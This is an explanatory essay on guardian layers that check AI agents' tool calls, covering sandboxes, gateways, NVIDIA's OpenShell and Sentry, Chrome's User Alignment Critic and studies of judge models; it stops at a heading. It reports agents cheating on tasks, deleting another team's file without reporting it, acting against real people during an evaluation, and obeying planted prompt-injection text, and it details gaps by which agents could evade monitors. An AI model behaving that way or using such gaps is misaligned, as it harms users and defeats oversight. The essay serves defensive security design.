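# A guardian layer over AI agents: how it could protect users, where it falls short, and the risk of a single point of failure

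## What a guardian layer is and what it protects users from

A guardian layer is a component that sits between AI agents and the tools they use to act. It checks each action an agent attempts, such as sending a message or making a payment, and can stop it before it takes effect. One layer may monitor many agents on behalf of the people those agents work for. The idea comes from computer security, where designers since the 1970s have put a single checking component between programs and the files they open. Companies and researchers published or deployed a series of such designs for AI agents in 2025 and 2026.

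If ten agents rely on one guardian for every check, a fault in the guardian leaves all ten unprotected or halts them all. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure. Whether a guardian layer makes users safer therefore depends on both what it can catch and how much harm results when it fails.

### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model by itself produces text. A task agent is an AI system that does a job for a user by acting through software tools, so it can buy a train ticket as well as recommend a train. The difference lies mostly in the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it a loop, context, tools and memory. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* lists harnesses including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

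The loop begins when the harness gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command, sending an email or paying a sum to an account. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the text that the model reads before its next step. The model then produces another call, and the loop repeats until the job ends. Almost everything an agent does to the outside world passes through a tool call, which makes the call the natural place for a check.

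The context also makes the agent vulnerable, because it holds the user's instructions next to whatever the agent has fetched, including web pages and emails by strangers, and the model reads all of it as one stretch of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a page, file or message, and an agent that reads it mistakes the text for an instruction. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, calls this "indirect prompt injection" because the text reaches the agent through content it retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or the result of an earlier tool call.

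An agent can harm its user by making mistakes or exceeding its instructions, by following instructions that someone else planted in text it reads, or by serving the company that runs it against the user's interests.

### Error and overreach

An agent can do damage without any attacker, by misreading a request or by pursuing the goal in a way the user would not have allowed. Some of the best current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable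 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), so the exact order of the lowest scorers means little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is much too large to be chance.

Cheating here covers more than faking a test result. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a storage cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

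Even the low cheating rates add up for someone whose agents run 30 errands a day. At 0.8%, an agent would cheat about once every four days, and at 4.1%, more than once a day. These estimates are probably too high, since a test scenario presumably contains a tempting shortcut and most errands do not.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* links this to everyday use, where a model that pursues a goal by unauthorised means may cause harm, especially when the stakes are high. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five models took shortcuts, used workarounds or did things the rules explicitly prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

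Some of this behavior has extended beyond the test environments. NVIDIA notes that within a few weeks in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported agents operating beyond their intended boundaries. In AISI's case, the agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightening internet access and adding monitoring of agents as they run. These agents had reduced safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a consumer product would misbehave.

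The record from ordinary use is larger but less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. Nobody has verified them, and a language model sorted them into categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports and destructive action in 17.2%; 121 reports, or 3.4%, describe irreversible or critical harm. People seldom post about an agent that did what they asked, so these are percentages of complaints and don't show how often agents fail per task.

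The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reason for optimism about how much of this a guardian could catch. It counts 25 incidents in which an agent both overreached and deceived, and 5 in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the logs in any of these incidents, so the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. I am less sure that it could have caught every one.

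A catalogue can include only incidents that someone noticed, so an agent that erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in it.

Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected it. A guardian that blocks one agent's bad action may therefore also need to hide the attempt from the other agents.

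### Planted instructions

A hijacked agent may be following instructions diligently, but some of those instructions come from an attacker. Models that seldom cheat don't necessarily resist this best. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheated less. At the weak end, attacks on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts. If that means at least one success in 15 tries, and if the tries were independent, each had about a 17% chance of working, so an attacker who could send 15 emails would very likely succeed even though each one would usually fail.

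PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in simulated office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in the result, and a successful attack on each provider's models is a much weaker finding than a high success rate on all of them. Still, these attacks are reason enough not to rely on the model alone to spot a planted instruction.

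### Agents that serve their operator

Many people will use agents that a company supplies and runs. That company, the operator, writes the agent's standing instructions and may profit from choices the user would not make. The agent could therefore work against the user even without a mistake or an outside attacker. For example, a shopping agent could put the shop that pays commission at the top of every list, or a subscription service's agent could make cancelling tedious.

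There is little evidence on how often this happens. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on Gray Swan's Dark Patterns benchmark, named after design tricks that steer users against their own interests. That score comes from testing a model and doesn't measure what operators instruct models to do.

A guardian layer protects users least against slanted advice, which reaches them as a reply, often without a tool call that the guardian could block. If the operator also supplies the guardian, its rules are unlikely to forbid what earns the operator money.

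### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force had a comparable problem with human users instead of AI agents. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but any of them might write a program to seize control of it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported on behalf of an expert panel that existing systems could not withstand such a user. The designers of those systems had assumed a benign environment, so the controls contained accidents and errors but not deliberate attacks.

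The remedy that grew out of this work is the reference monitor. It stands between subjects (people and running programs) and objects (files, devices and the like), and checks each access against a policy. It has to meet three demands:

1. The system always invokes it. Every access goes through the monitor, with no side door.

2. Nobody it supervises can tamper with it, or with the rules it applies.

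3. It is small enough to verify, so that people can examine the whole of it and satisfy themselves that it works.

Anderson gave a good reason for the third demand. Teams of testers had been trying to break into computer systems to show their weaknesses, and every known attempt had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have proved little, because testing can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain.

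All three demands carry over to agents. A guardian fails the first if it checks payments but not the browser, through which an agent could reach the bank's website. It fails the second if an agent can edit the guardian's settings file. The third is hard for many modern designs to meet because they use an AI model to assess actions, and nobody can read through a large model and confirm what it will do in every case. A short program with fixed rules can come much closer to meeting this demand.

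### Deciding and enforcing

A guardian layer does two jobs that designers can separate. The decision point decides whether to allow an action, and the enforcement point lets the action through or stops it. Similarly, when someone pays by card, the bank's computer approves or declines the payment, and the shop's terminal completes or refuses the sale.

Separating the decision point from the enforcement points is useful because they have different requirements. Every path to a tool must have an enforcement point, so there may be dozens of them, but each can be simple. The decision point benefits from a wide view and one consistent set of rules, so designers tend to centralise it. A faulty decision point gives wrong answers, while a missing enforcement point lets the agent use a tool without any check.

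In NVIDIA's version, summarized as "Above proposes; below decides," the model and the harness sit above a line and can only propose actions. The environment below the line, which the agent cannot alter, has the authority to allow or block them. NVIDIA would treat everything above the line as possibly "mistaken, compromised, or adversarial", which is close to the three sources of harm. But the operator normally writes the policy below the line as well, so an agent that serves the operator against the user could pass every check. NVIDIA also concedes that a policy can be wrong, in which case the layer will consistently enforce the wrong thing.

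### The name "guardian agent"

The term "guardian agent" comes from business, chiefly from the research and advisory firm Gartner, and Microsoft now uses it for its Guardian Agents. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines guardian agents as "AI designed to monitor other AI". It argues that there will soon be too much AI for the available humans to oversee, and that a person who faces a constant stream of approval requests is a weak safeguard anyway.

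Deloitte's *Taking a first step* describes Gartner's classification, in which monitors track what agents do for later follow-up and reviewers check the agents' output for accuracy and acceptable use. Protectors automatically adjust or block actions and permissions while the agents are running.

A guardian layer needs the protector's power to block, since a monitor alone would only record that the money had gone. It is also broader than Gartner's definition suggests, because some or all of its checks may be ordinary programs without AI. Deloitte allows for guardians that a company adds after its agents are in place. Anderson would have been sceptical, because the 1972 study held that security had little chance of working unless designers built it in from the start.

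### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose one person has a mail agent, a shopping agent and a banking agent, all under one guardian. An invoice for £1,900 arrives by email from a firm the user has paid before, but with changed bank details. The mail agent reads it and passes the details on. The banking agent then receives a request to pay the new account and issues a tool call to make the payment. An enforcement point in front of the payment tool holds the call while the decision point determines how to handle it.

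Each agent is doing its normal job, since the mail agent is meant to read mail and the banking agent is meant to pay invoices. The firm may really have moved to another bank, or the mail agent may have misread a digit of the account number. A fraudster may also have sent the invoice, perhaps with a hidden line telling the agent to pay at once, which would be prompt injection. If the fraudster left that line out and relied only on the false account number, a filter that looks for planted commands would find nothing.

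The guardian can make two kinds of error with a payment. It can let a fraudulent one through, or it can stop a genuine one, leaving the firm unpaid and the user annoyed. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Blocking every payment to a new account would eliminate misses of this kind, but it would also stop the user from ever paying anyone new.

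A better answer requires facts held by different agents. The banking agent has the old account number, the mail agent has the message in which the new one first appeared, and the shopping agent may have a record of whether the user ordered anything from the firm. A guardian over all three could combine these facts, which is the main reason to share one. But it would also have access to the user's correspondence, purchases and money all at once. Anderson saw the same problem in the shared computers of 1972, where the concentration of data and control made the machine "a uniquely attractive target".

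## Where the layer sits and how agents are kept from going around it

A guardian can hold the £1,900 payment only if the request reaches an enforcement point before it reaches the bank. Whether the layer catches every request, as a reference monitor must, depends mostly on where its builders put the check. They can put it inside the agent's harness, at a network gateway, in the operating system or on separate hardware. A check further from the agent is harder for the agent to tamper with, but it usually has less information about what the agent is trying to do.

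### A hook inside the harness

A hook is a small program that the harness runs before each tool call. It receives the call in its clearest form, including the tool's name and, for a payment, the amount and account number. Builders can also give it the user's request and everything the agent has read so far, so it is a good place to check an action against what the user asked for.

The hook cannot check what happens after a tool starts. It can inspect a command that the agent runs through a tool, but a script started by that command may open files and connections without another tool call. The hook also works only while the harness keeps running it, so an agent that can edit the harness's code or settings could turn the check off, perhaps by accident while tidying a configuration file.

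For this reason, NVIDIA considers the harness a poor place for a security guarantee. Some harnesses let developers replace core parts with plugins, and a layer built to be easily modified cannot reliably protect itself from modification. Safety logic in the harness also relies on assumptions about model behavior that go out of date as models improve. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor come with guardrails that NVIDIA calls valuable, but those guardrails also sit inside the agent.

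### A gateway on the network

A network gateway is a server that checks an agent's outgoing traffic before passing it on. It catches requests from scripts as well as from tool calls, and one gateway can serve agents built on different harnesses.

Most of this traffic is encrypted. Without decrypting it, a gateway can detect that the banking agent is contacting the bank, but not that it is paying £1,900 to a new account. Decrypting the traffic exposes those details to the gateway, along with everything else the user sends. Either way, the gateway can't detect actions that send nothing over the network, such as an agent deleting the user's photos from a laptop.

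An agent can avoid the gateway only if it has a second route to the internet. Some systems leave one open because they only set a preference for using the gateway, which programs can ignore. A stricter design removes every route except the gateway.

### A sandbox in the operating system

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to files, processes and network connections. A sandbox limits which of these the kernel lets an agent use. Unlike a hook, the sandbox also limits any script or helper program that the agent starts.

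However, the kernel handles files and connections without any record of their purpose. It can detect that a program is contacting the bank but not whether the payment is genuine. A sandbox also might not have stopped the agent that deleted another team's file. The sandbox could have made that file read-only, but an agent that clears a shared cache presumably needs permission to delete files there.

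To escape a well-configured sandbox, an agent would have to gain control of the kernel, usually by exploiting a flaw in it. A more mundane risk is that the person who sets up the sandbox gives the agent too much access.

### Separate hardware

A data processing unit, or DPU, is a processor with its own memory and software that handles a server's network traffic. A check that runs on the DPU keeps working even if an agent takes over the server's operating system. To get around the check, the agent would have to take over the DPU as well, or find a connection that does not pass through it.

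The DPU can inspect traffic, but like any other gateway, it has difficulty with encrypted traffic. Some designs also let it read the server's memory, though its software has to work out from raw memory what the programs are doing. It might detect a deletion there only after the file is gone. The DPU covers only the server it is attached to, so it doesn't cover an agent running on the user's phone.

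### OpenShell and Sentry

NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, combines a sandbox, a network checkpoint and separate hardware. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) compares the idea to browser tabs, which isolate each page to keep a malicious one from infecting the whole computer. The software part, OpenShell, confines the agent. The hardware part, Sentry, runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU and monitors the agent from outside.

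NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this division of labour because it sells the chips for every part. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*). However, OpenShell is open source and Sentry is optional, according to Mascellino (2026), *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. So a company can adopt the software without the hardware check.

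NVIDIA's October reference architecture (2026), a blueprint for companies building the system, describes OpenShell's four parts. The sandbox holds the agent, and each sandbox has a supervisor that checks outgoing requests against the policy. A component called the Gateway manages the sandboxes and policies of a whole fleet, but the supervisor does the work of a network gateway. The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy stay below a ceiling the organisation has set. If they don't, it can identify a specific action that would exceed the ceiling, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell* explains.

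An earlier version put the supervisor inside each sandbox, where it started the agent as a restricted process, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. The October design runs the supervisor completely separately from the sandbox, which makes it harder to tamper with, because an agent that took over its sandbox would still not have access to the supervisor.

Sentry has two main parts. DOCA Tower decrypts traffic and checks it against written rules, and DOCA Argus reads the server's memory to identify what is running there. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how the two work together, for example by allowing access only if the agent's software matches an approved list. AI models can also classify the agent's communications to detect a change in its behaviour.

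Argus observes and reports, while related tools on the same hardware can block traffic. The overview *Vera BlueField-4 STX* lists DOCA Vault for file traffic and DOCA Flow for network traffic. TrendAI's *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA* describes a vendor's tampering scenario, not a measured result, in which an unauthorised process tries to change an agent's configuration files. Argus detects that the process has opened a file for writing and reports the process and user responsible.

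### One payment through the design

Suppose the user's banking agent runs in this system and has just received the invoice with new bank details. Its payment request would travel as follows:

1. Before any agent code runs, the sandbox checks that the kernel protections it requires are available, and it refuses to start without them. The supervisor confirms the boundary and permits the launch.

2. The harness sends the invoice and the user's instructions to the model. They cross the BlueField-4 unit, which sits on the server's only path to the model, and DOCA Tower checks them against its rules.

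3. The model replies with a tool call to pay £1,900. The reply comes back along the same path, so Sentry can inspect the proposed payment before the harness receives it.

4. The harness runs the payment tool, which tries to contact the bank. The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, so the request goes through a private channel to the supervisor.

5. The supervisor looks up the destination and the program making the request. It also compares the program's digital fingerprint with the one it recorded at first use, and refuses the connection if the program has changed. If the policy does not list the bank, the supervisor blocks the request and shows it to the operator, who can approve the new destination.

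6. If the operator has written rules for this service, the supervisor applies them to the request itself. It can let the agent read a balance but block a payment. It then supplies the credential, and the request leaves for the bank.

Sentry sits on the path to the model. Whatever the agent reads has to reach the model before it can influence the next step, so Sentry can inspect much of the context that a hook would have, which is unusual for such a distant check. It can also stop the agent from choosing further actions by cutting off its access to the model. Programs the agent has already started might keep running, so a full quarantine has to stop those too.

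The fraudulent invoice could still pass every step, because the bank is an approved destination, the payment program is unchanged, and the user wants the agent to pay invoices. Only the account number is wrong. A rule that checks only the request type and web address would miss it, and Sentry's rules would catch it only if someone had written one about new payees or a classifier flagged the message as suspicious.

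### Response times and default settings

Pogorelec reports NVIDIA's claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds and that a connection to ServiceNow's business software can revoke an agent's access within seconds. NVIDIA also claims that BlueField-4 can detect threats at up to 1,000 times the speed of some software-only methods.

The milliseconds appear to be counted from when Sentry detects a violation, and so to exclude the time detection takes. When Sentry checks a request before forwarding it, the delay does little harm, because the request is held until the check is done. The delay matters much more when a classifier checks traffic in parallel and flags a violation only after the request has gone through. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, an agent can send 1.25 megabytes in ten milliseconds, which is enough for a file of passwords. Quarantine also cannot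 reverse a payment that the bank has already accepted.

Default settings may matter more than speed. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that the policy does not list. But once an operator lists the bank, OpenShell by default allows any type of web request to it. If the operator then adds rules for particular requests, OpenShell starts in "audit" mode, which logs violations but still forwards the traffic. A rule against payments would therefore not stop any payments until someone switched the setting to "enforce".

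NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to check that the rules fit the agent's real work. This is reasonable because a wrong rule could block many harmless actions, but it relies on somebody remembering to switch to enforcement later. The supervisor is also designed to relay connections that do not use web protocols without reading their contents, and operators can exempt particular destinations from decryption.

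Permissions can also build up over time. When an operator approves a new destination, the approval lasts through restarts until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. An agent that has run for six months may have access to dozens of destinations it needed once. NVIDIA explains that OpenShell locks the limits on files and processes when it creates the sandbox, so those limits are more stable.

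### The rules behind the boundary

Under NVIDIA's principle, components above the boundary propose actions and components below it decide whether to allow them. In the payment example, this meant that neither the model nor the harness could open a connection to the bank. A harness can still consult the policy to avoid proposing calls that will fail, but that planning is only advisory. The supervisor makes the same decision however convincing the model's reasons are.

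The principle works only if the boundary is in place before the agent starts. In NVIDIA's design, the program that coordinates the agents requests a restricted environment from OpenShell and then starts the harness inside it. NVIDIA rejects the alternative of offering the sandbox as a tool that a running agent can call, because the agent could act without calling it.

The same approach extends to subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. Each gets its own environment with a limit on its permissions, and the coordinating program runs under a separate policy. Without these limits, an agent that isn't allowed to make payments could start a helper that is. But limiting each agent separately doesn't fully limit what they can do together. If one helper can read the user's medical letters and another can post to a website, together they could publish the user's diagnosis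 while each stays within its limits.

Another NVIDIA rule is that risk signals, such as a score for how unusual an agent's behaviour is, may reduce the agent's authority but never increase it. If a low score could unlock extra permissions, an attacker could gain them just by making a hijacked agent behave normally for a while. Under the rule, if a detector misses the attack, the agent still has only the permissions that the approved policy allows.

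A drawback of this rule is that false alarms can only reduce an agent's authority. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless actions and restricts the agent each time. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day would lose some authority about twice a day, and somebody would need a way to restore it. The rule can also conflict with another of the platform's principles, which is to give agents more authority when their reasoning is more visible. This happens if the system grants the extra authority automatically because the agent's reasoning looks reassuring. People can avoid the conflict by deciding on the extra authority in advance and writing it into the policy.

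### Permitted services and agents elsewhere

According to NVIDIA, any path that lets an agent change the outside world without a check is an architectural defect. Removing such paths from one server is hard but feasible. It is much harder when the action happens on someone else's server.

A permitted service can have effects far beyond the request the layer approved. Suppose an agent may add events to the user's calendar, and the user has linked the calendar to a service that books a taxi for every appointment. The guardian would check a harmless calendar entry, and the taxi company would charge the user without any further request from the agent. NVIDIA lists such uncontrolled effects among the common gaps in agent security. An agent can also leak data by sending the wrong data to a permitted destination.

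Narrower rules help. An operator could let the agent read the calendar but not add to it, although this would make the agent less useful. For high-impact actions, NVIDIA wants the system that performs the action to do the check. In the invoice example this would be the bank, which would have to accept the guardian's decisions or apply the user's rules itself. A user cannot arrange that alone, and a guardian's maker would have to negotiate it with each service.

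Agents run by third parties are a larger gap for consumers. OpenShell sets its boundary when an agent launches, so it cannot wrap an airline's booking agent that is already running on the airline's servers. A guardian could check what the user's own agents send to the airline and withhold the user's card number. But once the airline's agent has that number, it can charge the card without going through the guardian. NVIDIA recommends stating exactly which paths a security claim covers. By that standard, a description of a consumer guardian would have to list such third-party agents as exclusions.

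Cost may also keep many users from adopting the full design. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) describes the reference architecture's cost and management effort as considerable. The architecture extends to smaller machines that run agents locally, but most households would probably rely on a company to operate such a layer for them.

### What agents tell one another

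The security company Trend Micro credits OpenShell with enforcing policy outside the agent's process, but objects that a sandbox does not inspect what agents tell one another. Many agents communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to tools and other agents. In Trend Micro's example, a policy allows one agent to contact a billing server. OpenShell lets the agent's message through because the policy allows that destination, even if the agent is following instructions from a tool description that an attacker altered.

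The invoice example has the same structure. If the layer treats the mail agent's message to the banking agent as ordinary traffic between approved parties, it will not detect the step where a stranger's claim became a payment instruction.

Trend Micro cites a study of 847 attack scenarios in which success rates were 23% to 41% higher against systems using MCP than against comparable systems without it. It also cites a scan of over 9,000 MCP servers, 43% of which had flaws that could let an attacker run commands. These figures are a good reason to distrust MCP servers, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed against agents inside OpenShell, which would limit what a hijacked agent could do next.

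Later versions partly address the objection. The supervisor can now distinguish reading from writing in MCP traffic if an operator configures it to, so a billing agent could look up an invoice without being able to change one. Sentry should also be able to inspect a message from another agent when the receiving agent passes that message to its model. But it is much easier to give Sentry access to a message than to make it judge the message reliably, because a compromised mail agent could write "Please pay the attached invoice" just as an honest one would.

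Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the gap, because its TrendAI business sells security products that work with NVIDIA's. That is a reason to discount its emphasis somewhat, but the gap itself follows from how the sandbox works.

Its point about memory is harder to answer. Some agents keep notes from one job to the next, so a sentence that an attacker plants today could affect a decision next month. The guardian would process a change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit and, several weeks later, a tool call that the policy permits. Neither would look wrong by itself. To connect them, the layer would need to record where each note came from and keep that record for as long as the agent kept the note.

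## What the layer needs to see and which keys it holds

To trace a planted note from one month to the next, a guardian needs far more information than a single tool call contains. It also needs more information to judge the £1,900 invoice, because the call itself is an ordinary payment. A guardian layer can draw on six kinds of information, each of which reduces privacy, uses computing power or increases exposure to attack.

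| Input | Harm it helps the layer catch | Cost of access |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Actions the user never asked for | Reveals the user's plans |
| The proposed action | Forbidden or unusual actions, such as a payment above a limit | Requires a hook or decrypted traffic; reveals amounts and recipients |
| The agent's reasoning | A plan to deceive or to follow planted text, before the agent acts | May be incomplete, and may repeat an attacker's arguments to the judge |
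| The content the agent has read | Planted instructions and false claims, such as a changed account number | Exposes the judge to the same text; includes other people's private messages |
| The agent's history | Harm that builds up in small steps; repeated tries at a blocked action | More text to process at every check, and a long record to protect |
| The actions of the user's other agents | Fraud or leaks that involve several agents | Puts the user's mail, purchases and money within reach of one component |

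### How much each input helps

After the action itself, the user's request is probably the most useful thing for the layer to see. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents doing authorised security testing, where a client allows attacks on some systems and forbids them on others. Five professional testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs, and a majority of them judged 7.7% of the calls to be outside the permitted scope. Eight judge models then assessed every call with five different amounts of context.

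Judges given only a general policy and the proposed call had a median miss rate of 99.5%. Adding the user's request lowered that to between 6% and 40%, depending on the judge. The same scan can be legitimate on one server and a violation on another, and only the request distinguishes the two cases.

More context than that had mixed effects. For GLM-5.2, the most accurate judge overall, adding a list of the agent's earlier calls reduced the miss rate from 21% to 13%. Adding tool outputs and the agent's reasoning nearly doubled the cost, from $3.22 to $6.01 per thousand calls, and left the miss rate at 14%. Some judges became more lenient with more context. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 6% of violations with the request alone and 16% with the full record, although its false-block rate fell from about 12% to 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's miss rate rose from 19% to 56%. Perhaps a long and plausible history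 makes one bad call look like a normal next step. Each combination ran only once, so the small differences could be noise, but the increase for Sonnet is too large to be noise.

Other research finds more value in the agent's reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times, and found that monitors learned much less from the final answer than from the reasoning before it. Those tests examined whether a hint had influenced an answer. That influence may leave no trace in the answer itself, whereas an attack on a forbidden server is visible in the agent's tool call.

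Reading an agent's reasoning can also give earlier warning. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested how soon a monitor could tell that an agent would obey planted text. It used AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. On banking tasks, the monitors that read the reasoning scored 0.56 to 0.62 after 512 tokens (word fragments). The strong ones reached about 0.81 only after 1,024 tokens, and the typical agent's reasoning ran to 1,432. A guardian that checks each call before letting it through gains little from the earlier warning, because it can still stop the call once the reasoning is complete.

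### One invoice in three records

Suppose the user had ordered £1,900 of furniture from the firm and cancelled the order on Monday. The three agents' records would then contain the following:

- The shopping agent's record has a cancelled order, which is nothing unusual.
- The mail agent's record has an invoice that arrived on Tuesday, with the right order number and a bank account for payment. Firms send such emails every day.
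- The banking agent's record has several past payments to the firm and a request to pay it at a new account. That deserves some suspicion, but firms do change banks.

Together, the records show a demand for payment on a cancelled order, to an account that only one email links to the firm. That is suspicious enough to hold the payment until the user has called the firm on a number from an older invoice, although the firm could have changed banks and billed the order by mistake in the same week.

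There is some evidence that combining records helps in practice. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied people who spread a harmful project over many accounts. A monitor that grouped related activity from different accounts caught 65.8% of these projects, while one that read each conversation separately caught 55%. Both wrongly stopped about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The experiment covered users misusing agents, in simulated traffic far larger than one household's, so it is better evidence that combining records helps than of how much it would help a household.

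How the guardian combines information from several agents also matters. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that averages over a team can hide one agent's odd behaviour. If a guardian gave the user's three agents a single risk score, two normal agents could mask the third. The invoice check works because it links specific facts, such as an order number and an account number.

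### More context, more exposure

A judge model has to read the email to find out where the new account number came from, so it also reads whatever else the fraudster wrote there. A line claiming that the user has already approved the change might mislead the judge just as it misled the agent. The central trade-off in choosing inputs is that reading more can help the judge understand more, but also gives an attacker more ways to mislead it.

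Caldwell and colleagues describe the trade-off but did not measure it. The user's request and the policy come from trusted people, while tool outputs may come from an attacker. Nobody tried to mislead the judges in the experiment, so the researchers advise treating the accuracy of judges that were given more context as an upper bound.

One partial remedy is to mark outside text, for instance by re-encoding it, and tell the model not to obey marked text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that this cannot guarantee safety by itself. For any marking that preserves the content, there is a possible model that reacts to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the original. Marking may still work well with a particular model, but the safety then comes from that model's behavior.

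Another compromise is to have a separate model summarize what the agent has read and show the judge only the summary. In the *ScopeJudge* experiment, adding summaries of tool outputs raised GLM-5.2's cost by half and barely improved its accuracy. A faithful summary would not expose the invoice fraud either, because it would repeat the email's claim that the firm has changed its bank account.

The question the judge is asked can matter more than how much it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 2,828 simulated runs in which an agent encountered planted instructions. The agent obeyed them in about two thirds of the runs and ignored them in the rest.

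| What the judge read | What it rated | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | The intent of the tasks | 0.52 |
| The whole conversation | The agent's current action | 0.985 |
| The agent's current message only | The agent's current action | 0.92 |

The judge that rated intent did no better than chance, probably because the planted text was there whether or not the agent obeyed it. Its false-block rate was at least 63% at every setting. A judge that had the same context but rated the action did very well.

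The drop from 0.985 to 0.92 meant many more missed attacks. With a false-block rate of at most 10%, the judge that read everything missed 0.3% of the attacks, and the one that read a single message missed about 18%. However, the planted text targeted the agent, not the judge, and Pramod and colleagues caution that their benchmark does not measure resistance to a deliberate adversary.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic and Agent Origin Sets

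Google chose the narrow view for its Chrome browser. Chrome's agent, auto browse, opens websites and clicks on the user's behalf. Google launched it in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*). Parker (2025) explains how Google planned to protect the agent in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

A planning model reads the web pages and proposes each action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and vetoes it if it doesn't. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and can try another plan, or return control to the user after repeated failures.

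The Critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. Suppose the user wants a T-shirt, and a product review contains planted text telling the agent to open the user's webmail. The planner reads the review and may follow the planted instruction. The Critic doesn't receive the review's wording and only has to decide whether opening webmail helps to buy a T-shirt, which is easy.

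Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the Critic directly. A hijacked planner still chooses the action, so an attacker may influence how that action is described. How much this matters depends on what counts as metadata, which Parker does not list. An attacker could do little with a site address and the name of a button, but much more with a free-text explanation by the planner. Like the Critic, the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code works from a reduced record.

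Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can go. An origin is roughly a website, and a gating function that reads no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant to the task. The design has two sets:

- On read-only origins, the agent can take in content but cannot act.
- On read-writable origins, it can also click and type.

Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including an advertisement from another site embedded in a permitted page. If the planner proposes a new site, a variant of the Critic checks whether the site is relevant before Chrome opens it. A fixed rule also restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, because an address can carry private data to an attacker.

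With these limits, a hijacked shopping agent could pass data only to sites it needed for the shopping. But the first version simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the Critic and the origin limits among Chrome's current defences, but neither Google post gives a miss rate or a false-block rate for them.

The fraudulent invoice could probably get past both. If the user asks the agent to pay this month's invoices, the webmail site and the bank are both relevant, and a payment to a familiar firm fits the goal. The Critic would need the old account number to detect the fraud. Chrome's remaining protection is to ask the user to confirm before a payment, which leaves the decision to them. The design is much better suited to stopping an agent that strays from its task than one that does the right task with false information.

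### The history-aware guardian in ORBIT

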